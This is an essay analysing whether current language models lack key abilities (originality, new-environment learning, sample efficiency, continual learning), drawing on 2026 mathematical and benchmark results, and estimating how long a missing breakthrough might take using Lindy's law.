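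- come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data

He then decided that 1,000 or 3,000 times less was closer to what he meant. The change may be reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, and Demski was worried about this kind of change. The other two predictions leave room for argument over what counts as interesting or insightful. Still, a list written in advance is a much better test than a gap pointed out afterward.

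Demski's final estimate of about 30% seems to reflect the debate fairly. Benson-Tilsen showed that a rising trend can't justify being confident of AGI by 2030, but he gave much weaker reasons for nearly ruling it out.

### One missing idea instead of several

Other well-known sceptics agree that current methods won't lead to AGI but disagree about what is missing. Their differences change the forecast considerably.

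Byrnes expects a single discovery to be enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm. The whole design has to fit in the genome and changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets.

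Benson-Tilsen infers that intelligence needs many ideas because evolution took a long time to find it, whereas Byrnes infers that it needs few because what evolution found is small. Both facts could be true of the same discovery, just as a short proof can take centuries to find. Byrnes suggests that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, may be an example.

If Byrnes is right, the GPT-1 to GPT-4 step is a misleading unit for measuring the remaining gap. He guesses that the new kind of AI would reach human level with about a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022. Companies would therefore already have far more computing power than they need. He also guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work. He expects this in "probably 5–25 years", which is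 much sooner than Benson-Tilsen's median.

These are very strong claims, and Byrnes offers little direct evidence for them. Many laboratories have studied the cortex for decades, and he admits that nobody knows how it works. In the same essay, he states that language models will never reach superintelligence but says he won't argue for that claim there.

His 2026 statements are narrower. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March, he argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning just by imitating people who have it. He left open whether developers could supply that ability in another way, for example with a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model. In June, he regretted having described his view as predicting a plateau. He pointed out that chess programs get much better every couple of years and still won't take over the world. Language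 models might improve in the same way while remaining bad at something essential. This version is harder to refute, because no amount of progress on existing benchmarks counts against it. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) nevertheless introduces him as still expecting a ruthless superintelligence.

### Diminishing returns from known methods

Ruthenis focuses on the limits of existing methods. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that larger models would bring steeply diminishing returns and that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He also predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond tasks whose results are easy to check, and that agents would be reliable only in fixed environments.

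These predictions have done rather badly. We can't use GPT-5 to test the prediction about size, because OpenAI trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on the company's own research tasks, which are messier than benchmark problems. Ruthenis did expect models to beat FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

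Later in 2025, in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, he separated his doubts into four scenarios. He compares current models to sleepwalkers because they respond to the patterns of familiar problems instead of the problem in front of them.

| Scenario | Ruthenis's probability |
|---|---|
| Models are already generally intelligent and will improve steadily to superintelligence | 5% |
| Models are not generally intelligent, but more of the same work will suddenly make them so | 10% |
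| Models never become generally intelligent, but automate their own improvement anyway | 5% |
| Models do neither | 80% |

Even if current AI is missing something, we may not be safe for now, because the second or third scenario could happen. In the second, developers supply the missing ability without a new idea, and in the third, AI becomes extremely powerful without that ability. Ruthenis thinks such a system might be able to kill everyone through speed, numbers and familiar skills, though he would bet against it. He also thinks language models could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent, so he would not count their recent proofs as evidence against his main scenario.

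He thought that few pieces were missing and that it was implausible that finding a better approach would take as long as ten years, so his 80% does not imply a long wait. In March he had guessed a longer time, 5 to 15 years.

### Different routes and added components

In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours neural networks that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Unlike Byrnes, he is describing an existing research programme, so some of what he thinks is missing may need to be developed more than discovered.

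Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that neural networks are useful but argues that they need other components, especially systems that work with explicit symbols and rules. He disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

Companies already do some of what Marcus recommends. Their models run code, use calculators and check mathematical proofs with separate programs, all of which manipulate symbols by fixed rules. Marcus can fairly take this as support for his view, but it also weakens his view as an argument for long timelines, since developers can add such components without first making a fundamental discovery.

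### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that sceptics often cite as evidence of expert opinion. Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote it between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). AAAI also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI 2025).

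The question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, not just language models. It did not cover how many new ideas AGI needs, how soon researchers will find them, or whether systems short of AGI could be dangerous. Respondents may also have understood "current approaches" differently. OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared while the panel was at work, and perhaps only some respondents counted its training method as current.

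The sample also matters, because 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia, compared with 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were in North America. By contrast, Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, though he disagrees with them.

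A respondent could be among the 76% and still expect AGI soon. Demski, for example, thought that larger training runs alone were unlikely to be enough by 2030, but he expected researchers to keep finding new methods.

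## The abilities said to be missing, tested on current systems

The four abilities that sceptics most often say language models lack are having original ideas, learning in unfamiliar environments, learning from little data, and continuing to learn after training. In 2026 models made large gains in unfamiliar environments and in original mathematics. There is much less public evidence about learning from little data or after training, and most of it still supports the sceptics.

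### Original ideas in mathematics

Training gives a language model little direct practice in originality. Pretraining rewards it for continuing text as people would, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for answers that pass a test. Neither rewards it for inventing a concept that others will find useful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen cites poor performance on truly novel tasks as one sign that current systems don't yet have the makings of a strong mind.

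Open mathematical problems are a good test of this because a model can't have memorised a solution nobody has found, and a computer can check a proof however strange it looks.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many cases. OpenAI says each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

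About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, or whether the result matters. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

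The checks have already found errors. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because one contained a sign error that also affected the other two. It revised 14 more. That many corrections is not alarming for new mathematics, but most of the 722 manuscripts have had little outside scrutiny.

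Mathematicians also worry about how the companies present their results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so OpenAI's model may have produced two different proofs. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, so that claim can't yet count as evidence.

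### How often the models succeed

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model got results on about 9% of them, and OpenAI claims full solutions to about 6%. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has published the prompts for only ten. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

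Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he thought difficult and significant. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours to work. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

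Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, which brought the number of problems it had solved to five. Astra solved two of the five on every attempt and the other three only some of the time. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all, almost all of it on failed attempts. Astra would probably solve a few more problems with more attempts, but most of the list seemed to be beyond it.

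The score of 2 in 68 probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because Astra had to write each proof in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of that code proved results that the 18-page proof could cite.

The score was also out of date within three months. Bloom had chosen the 68 problems for their difficulty, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release.

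### New proofs and new concepts

One result that stood out in the October release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

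Number theorists have studied this proof more closely than most of the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the model succeeded by finding hidden connections between old concepts, though number theorists had long expected such a result to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques used in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so outsiders don't know how much computing or human help it took.

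On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the code to about 76,000 lines within the week with Claude's help.

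Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

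However, the proof is poor evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had been combining two quite different ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting. He steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him and proposed steps including one he expects to astonish other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts these repeated, expert-guided attempts with the simple prompts behind OpenAI's October results. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody outside it can check who contributed what.

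It is too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to create a new kind of mathematics or connect areas that had seemed unrelated. The October result made connections, and the full proof may have done more. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an explanation of the proof for human readers, but his 265-page draft of 22 November was incomplete.

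Models have so far shown that they can combine existing ideas very well, but a sceptic can fairly say that inventing concepts is a different ability. Still, mathematicians win prizes for surprising combinations, so combining ideas covers a good deal of what people used to call creativity. It may also be enough to make models dangerous, since an attacker can do great harm by combining known techniques, and many advances in AI have come the same way.

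### Research without a proof checker

Outside mathematics, the evidence for original work by AI is much weaker. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in discovering the enzyme system. The New York Times then asked in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) how much of the discovery was Claude's. A research group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

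If the group is right, Claude began with much of what it needed to make the discovery. It might still have contributed something important, such as seeing what the findings had in common. Until someone compares what the group had told Claude with what Claude added, the enzyme is not good evidence for either side.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in their July study by taking research questions from unpublished papers. Those papers were in machine learning, so the study also bears on how soon AI could automate AI research. The original authors rejected the two papers written by agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The team repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

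Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Developers have also released stronger models since. Even so, the result is close to what sceptics predict. The agents could run the experiments but could not turn them into research that an expert would accept. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions, and choosing a question is often the hardest part of research.

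The contrast with mathematics probably arises because a program can immediately check whether a Lean proof is correct, but no program can check whether an experiment is worth running. Developers can use millions of these proof checks in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by warning that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, and the danger of automated AI research depends largely on how much of that research has a definite test.

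### Learning in new environments

People can pick up an unfamiliar game without instructions and soon work out what they have to do. Language models did badly on the visual puzzles that Demski mentioned in 2025, from a test called ARC-AGI. Sceptics took this to mean that models had memorised a vast number of solutions but could not work out new ones. If so, models might need a new way to build an understanding of a situation while they are in it.

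The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, released a third version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that a model has not seen before, and it works like this:

1. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and a short list of possible actions, with no explanation of the rules or the goal.
2. It tries an action and sees how the grid changes.
3. From these changes it has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning.
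4. When it completes a level, it moves to another that builds on the same rules.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so the model gains little by pressing buttons until something works. People can solve all the games.

The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The foundation checked these scores on games it does not publish.

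Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI prefers, when the foundation tested it with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, or what the model keeps in view during a long session. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports both scores from the same day, so the difference reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time.

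The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, because earlier models didn't have OpenAI's features. The 99.9% score is more relevant for judging what the technology can do, since anyone using Astra for serious work would want the better harness. The same model got both scores, so it could evidently work out the games, and it probably lost points on the standard harness when it lost track of what it had already learned.

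Sceptics still have some good replies. The games are small, every action has a visible result, and a mistake sets the player back only a few moves. A company's first week with a new supplier has none of these features. Developers can also train their models on the games the foundation publishes, or on thousands of similar ones, which makes the hidden games more familiar. And models have mastered a test in this series before. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, but sceptics had found other things it couldn't do.

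Still, the claim that models can't learn the rules of a new environment can now be defended only for larger, messier environments. In six months, the best score rose from almost zero to well over half, and the improvement required no publicly known new idea. GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test was overcome in the same way.

### Sample efficiency

Language models are much less sample-efficient than children, meaning that they need far more examples to reach a given level of skill. A child hears or reads about 100 million words by the early teens, while developers trained the large open models of 2025 on roughly 300,000 times as much text. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that people learn by a better method, which AI researchers have yet to find.

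The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this difference is avoidable. Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, many of them from children's books and speech to children. Another track allows only 10 million. The organisers test the models on grammar and general understanding of language.

The results changed Demski's mind. He had thought that the models' need for so much data might reflect a basic flaw in deep learning. But entrants made small changes to the transformer and trained repeatedly on the same text, and he concluded that this was enough to match GPT-2. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. He therefore expected companies that ran short of text to adopt similar methods, and thought their models might then also generalize better to new cases.

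GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to about 7 billion words, so the BabyLM models matched it with roughly 70 times less text. The methods behind this large reduction needed no great discovery. But GPT-2 was already four years old when the challenge began, and it could barely stay on a subject for a page. A child who has come across 100 million words can follow an argument, plan a day and tell a lie, so the models reached a much lower level with the same amount of text.

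Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, and he made his prediction about training data after Demski had brought up BabyLM. Demski asked whether deep learning could reach a fixed level with as many words as a child encounters, whereas Benson-Tilsen asked whether it could keep up with the best systems of the day with far less data. To match a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, a developer could use only 120 billion tokens by his first figure (300 times less data), or 12 billion by his last (3,000 times less). No developer appears to have reported anything close to this.

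The comparison with children is also unclear. Children see, touch and move for years, so a count of words leaves out most of what they learn from. Evolution also gave them a head start. One could argue that pretraining is the model's equivalent of evolution, so a fair comparison starts after it. Models learn quickly at that stage. GPT-3 could use an invented word after one definition, and to score well on ARC-AGI-3, a model must learn each game in about as few moves as a person.

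How much sample efficiency matters therefore depends on the danger. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, so models have become good at hacking even though they learn from it inefficiently. Sample efficiency could matter far more in fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as laboratory biology, or where the work is so new that there is nothing to train on.

### Continual learning

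GPT-4 did not learn from experience, and its successors largely don't either. A model's parameters stay fixed after release. Critics compare it to an employee always on the first day of a job, who may be brilliant and well read but doesn't know the customers or remember what went wrong last week.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives this as his main reason for expecting AGI later than many in the industry do. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away after the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He thinks improving a model's work by rewriting its prompt is much the same.

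Developers can work around the problem by putting the relevant history into the model's context, having the model keep notes, or training it further.

A context of a million tokens, like GPT-5.4's, holds around 750,000 words, enough for a large manual and months of correspondence. A model can learn a pattern from such material very well, but it keeps nothing when the session ends and has to process it all again next time.

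Notes last longer, because an agent can write its findings to a file and read them later. The agent that Epoch AI used for the Erdős problems had this kind of persistent memory, along with a to-do list and the ability to hand work to assistants, and it could run for up to 72 hours. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that better context management can help a great deal within one task. But notes can hold only what the agent can put into words, and Patel's example of the saxophone student shows why that may not be enough.

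Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the parameters and so comes closest to how people learn. But a network often loses old knowledge as it gains new knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model new facts and then retested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters. When they updated only the few memory slots most relevant to each new fact, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

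*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach. The researchers show a model a demonstration of a task, let it answer with the demonstration in view, and train it to give similar answers without the demonstration. Because the model learns from answers in its own words, training disturbs less of what it already knows. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

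These results make it less likely that continual learning requires a great discovery, since both methods build on familiar techniques. But the experiments were short and covered only a handful of tasks. Nobody has publicly shown a model that learns the way a useful employee does, over years, from experience that is mostly unlabelled and sometimes misleading, while judging what is worth remembering.

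Companies can train new models as a slow substitute. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so anything it learned from how people used one could help improve the next. This is a crude form of the repeated retraining that Steven Byrnes left open as a way around his objection. It is too slow for learning one customer's habits, and companies often promise not to train on their customers' data. Both obstacles are less serious for a model that does AI research inside the company that trains it.

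### How the sceptics' predictions have done

Benson-Tilsen made his three predictions in 2025 for "the next few years", so all of them could still turn out wrong. Ruthenis made more predictions in March 2025, and the deadlines for several have passed. The table shows their status at the end of November 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen: models won't come up with many interesting mathematical concepts on their own | many new proofs, no widely recognised new concept | holds so far, but mathematicians have yet to digest the proofs |
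| Benson-Tilsen: models won't do insightful science on their own | enzyme discovery disputed, two research papers rejected | unresolved |
| Benson-Tilsen: models won't match their contemporaries with 300 times less data | no known example | holds so far |
| Ruthenis: GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 | not tested |
| Ruthenis: GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | wrong about the models sold under those names |
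| Ruthenis: agents will fail outside the environments they trained in | 62.7% on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games | mostly wrong |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning won't generalise much beyond easily checked work | gains on OpenAI's research tasks, failures with Kirgis and colleagues | unresolved |
| Ruthenis: models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026 | right about the result, too early |
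| Ruthenis: longer reasoning won't lead to "math being solved" | Riemann hypothesis proved, most attempted problems still open | unresolved, but much less likely than it looked |
| Ruthenis: reports of innovation by AI will prove misleading | some did, but the Riemann proof passed every check | wrong as a general rule |

Whether Benson-Tilsen's prediction about science has failed depends partly on whether mathematics counts as science. If it does, the October proof about the zeros of the zeta function was certainly insightful, and the prediction fails unless OpenAI's staff gave the model substantial help. If science means learning about the physical world, nothing comparable has happened. His prediction about concepts includes the words "many" and "on their own", so even a new concept in the October proof would not refute it.

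Ruthenis's prediction about GPT-6 deserves some leniency, because he expected that name to go to a model trained with about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, and OpenAI has instead relied on other kinds of training. But he also expected "meaningless benchmark jumps" more broadly, and a model's ability to break into a widely used browser is more serious than that.

Ruthenis was right to be suspicious of announcements. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, which is useful but not a discovery. The enzyme dispute may turn out to be similar. But Ruthenis was wrong to expect all such reports to end this way, and Lean now makes it much easier to tell a real proof from a false one.

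*A Bear Case* also contains an exception that now matters more than most of its predictions. Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his forecast might no longer hold. AI has not solved mathematics in his sense, since OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine tenths of the problems it tried. But his later view, that formal mathematics doesn't require general intelligence, would let him keep his forecast even if AI did solve it. A critic could call this moving the goalposts. That criticism would be easier to judge if he named a task outside mathematics that would change his mind and that AI could do long before it could replace people altogether.

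## How long a missing breakthrough would take to arrive

If AI still lacks a basic idea, nobody can rule out that researchers will find it next year. People who think such an idea is missing often conclude that dangerous AI is decades away, but that conclusion also depends on how long the idea will take to find. The size of the idea matters too, because some inventions save companies a few months of work, while others might take AI past several dangerous thresholds at once.

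### How much one breakthrough is worth

People usually measure AI breakthroughs against the transformer. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records his 2023 guess that AI will become smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

One measure of the transformer's importance is how much less compute a developer needs with it than with an older kind of network to predict text equally well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared about 230 models, a little under half of them transformers, and estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The forecaster behind the work-year calculation used a higher figure, 10 to 50, and credited it to Epoch AI. That figure probably comes from a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, *How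 fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* by Henry Josephson (2025), rather than from Epoch AI itself.

The forecaster then converted the saving into time. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a 10-fold to 50-fold saving equals about 2.1 to 3.6 years of algorithmic progress. But better algorithms had supplied only about a third of all progress in language models, so the forecaster counted the transformer as about a third of that time, or 9 to 15 months of progress overall. A more direct way to do the conversion is

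$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{\log G}{\log a + \log c}$$

where $G$ is the saving, $a$ is the yearly improvement in algorithms and $c$ is the yearly growth in compute. The threefold rate for $a$ has decent support for pretraining. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result halves, and they all fall between six and eight months.

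The forecaster doubted the answer and suspected that the field would be more than a year behind without the transformer. Experiments since then support that doubt. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Extending the curves gives a 77-fold saving in compute at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold saving at 2023 levels.

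| Saving from the transformer | Equivalent in algorithmic progress | Equivalent in all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 22 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold (Josephson's low figure) | 25 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold (Josephson's high figure) | 43 months | 17 months |
| 77-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 compute) | 47 months | 19 months |
| 352-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 compute) | 64 months | 26 months |

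These conversions assume that algorithms improve 3-fold and compute grows 5-fold each year. The last row is the least certain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and hardly anyone has studied how best to train very large LSTMs.

Effective compute grew by seven to eight orders of magnitude from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Another breakthrough as large as the transformer would equal between a ninth and a third of those orders of magnitude. Two such breakthroughs, the top of Yudkowsky's range, would still equal less than the full step from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

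This way of counting suits an idea that lets developers reach existing abilities with less compute, but it works badly for one that adds an ability no amount of compute would have produced, which is the kind most sceptics have in mind. The forecaster's example of a much larger jump was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which seemed to advance its field by at least five years, and perhaps by decades. The forecaster put the chance of a comparable jump at under 5% a year for any one field with checkable answers. A jump of that size in programming would matter most, since it could automate much of AI research.

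### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and estimates how long the missing breakthrough might take. His estimate depends on how far back the path to AGI split from the path to language models. If AGI will use deep learning but not language models, as Yann LeCun expects, researchers need one new idea as important as the transformer, which is nine years old. If the split came earlier, they need an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

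Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that predicts how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median forecast for another breakthrough of that importance is nine more years. For one as important as deep learning, it is sixteen. His main point is that the wait could be shorter. The rule gives a 25% chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within three years and of one like deep learning within about five, which is roughly when people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it anyway.

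The arithmetic is right. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that if the median remaining wait always equals the wait so far, the chance that it ends within $x$ more years is

$$P = \frac{x}{t+x}$$

where $t$ is the wait so far. With $t = 9$ and $x = 3$, this is 3/12, or 25%. The same formula gives a 25% chance that another transformer takes more than 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. Someone who finds the early dates alarming has to accept the late ones as equally likely.

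Ord also explains why such a rule might hold. Suppose breakthroughs come at random at some fixed average rate, and we initially think every rate up to a high maximum is equally likely. Each year without a breakthrough makes the high rates less plausible, so the expected wait gets longer even though nothing about the research has changed. The rule is for reasoning from almost no information, so someone who knows something specific about the missing idea, or about how close researchers are to it, should mostly use that instead.

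Alexander's calculation is for one breakthrough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas". Under Ord's assumptions, the chance of finding $m$ ideas within $x$ years is the single-idea chance raised to the power $m$:

| Ideas needed, each as large as the transformer | Chance within 5 years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3 years | 9 years |
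| 2 | 13% | 9 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 5% | 15 years | 35 years |

If two ideas are missing, Alexander's figure rises from three years to nine, which is still not very long. Even with three missing ideas, the chance within ten years is about 15%, well above Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 3% to 10% for ten to fifteen years. To reach an estimate that low, Benson-Tilsen has to think that the missing ideas are rarer than the transformer, or that more than three are missing.

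The answer also depends heavily on when someone asks. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given an 89% chance of another breakthrough as large by 2026. On Alexander's count, none came. One miss at those odds doesn't discredit the rule, but it is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The answer depends just as much on how large the missing breakthrough has to be. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024. If the missing idea is only as large as that one, the wait so far is two years, and the rule gives a 25% chance of another within eight months.

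Alexander argues that although good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, fields also attract more researchers over time, which roughly cancels this out. AI has attracted them unusually fast, so he thinks his dates are, if anything, too late. On Ord's formulas, if this growth made the yearly chance of a discovery rise in proportion to the time since 2017, the median wait for one idea would fall from nine years to under four. But if Benson-Tilsen is right about what most newcomers work on, the search for something different has grown much less than the field has.

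A new idea also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building larger models, and the data centres they need for that now exist. This seems broadly right, but a new kind of learner might need different data or chips. Engineers would also have to learn how it behaves, as they did with the transformer.

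His last argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law, is that companies have no reason to gamble on anything else while larger language models keep bringing returns. If the returns stop, he says, companies will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. If he is right, the lack of a breakthrough since 2017 is weak evidence about how hard the next one is to find, because companies have barely looked for it.

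This assumes that a good proposal already exists and that someone will recognise it. Gundlach's results suggest that it could be hard to recognise. An idea whose returns grow with scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest runs. Some ideas might even make small models worse. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory, which researchers tested in 2019 on models too small for memory to matter much. A company with a hundred proposals can't afford to try each of them in a full training run. But an overlooked idea may already be published, so the wait could end as soon as somebody tries it at the right scale.

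### If nothing is missing, and if one idea is

Yudkowsky's range is zero to two missing breakthroughs, and the difference between zero and one may matter more than the difference between one and two. One writer on AI risk has described how differently things would go with zero missing breakthroughs and with one.

If researchers already have every idea they need, people can watch AI improve in stages, from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, then a senior developer, a researcher and the head of a research group. The last few stages might take only months or weeks inside a company, but each system would be somewhat better than the one before. Developers would also need enormous data centres, which governments could inspect and limit.

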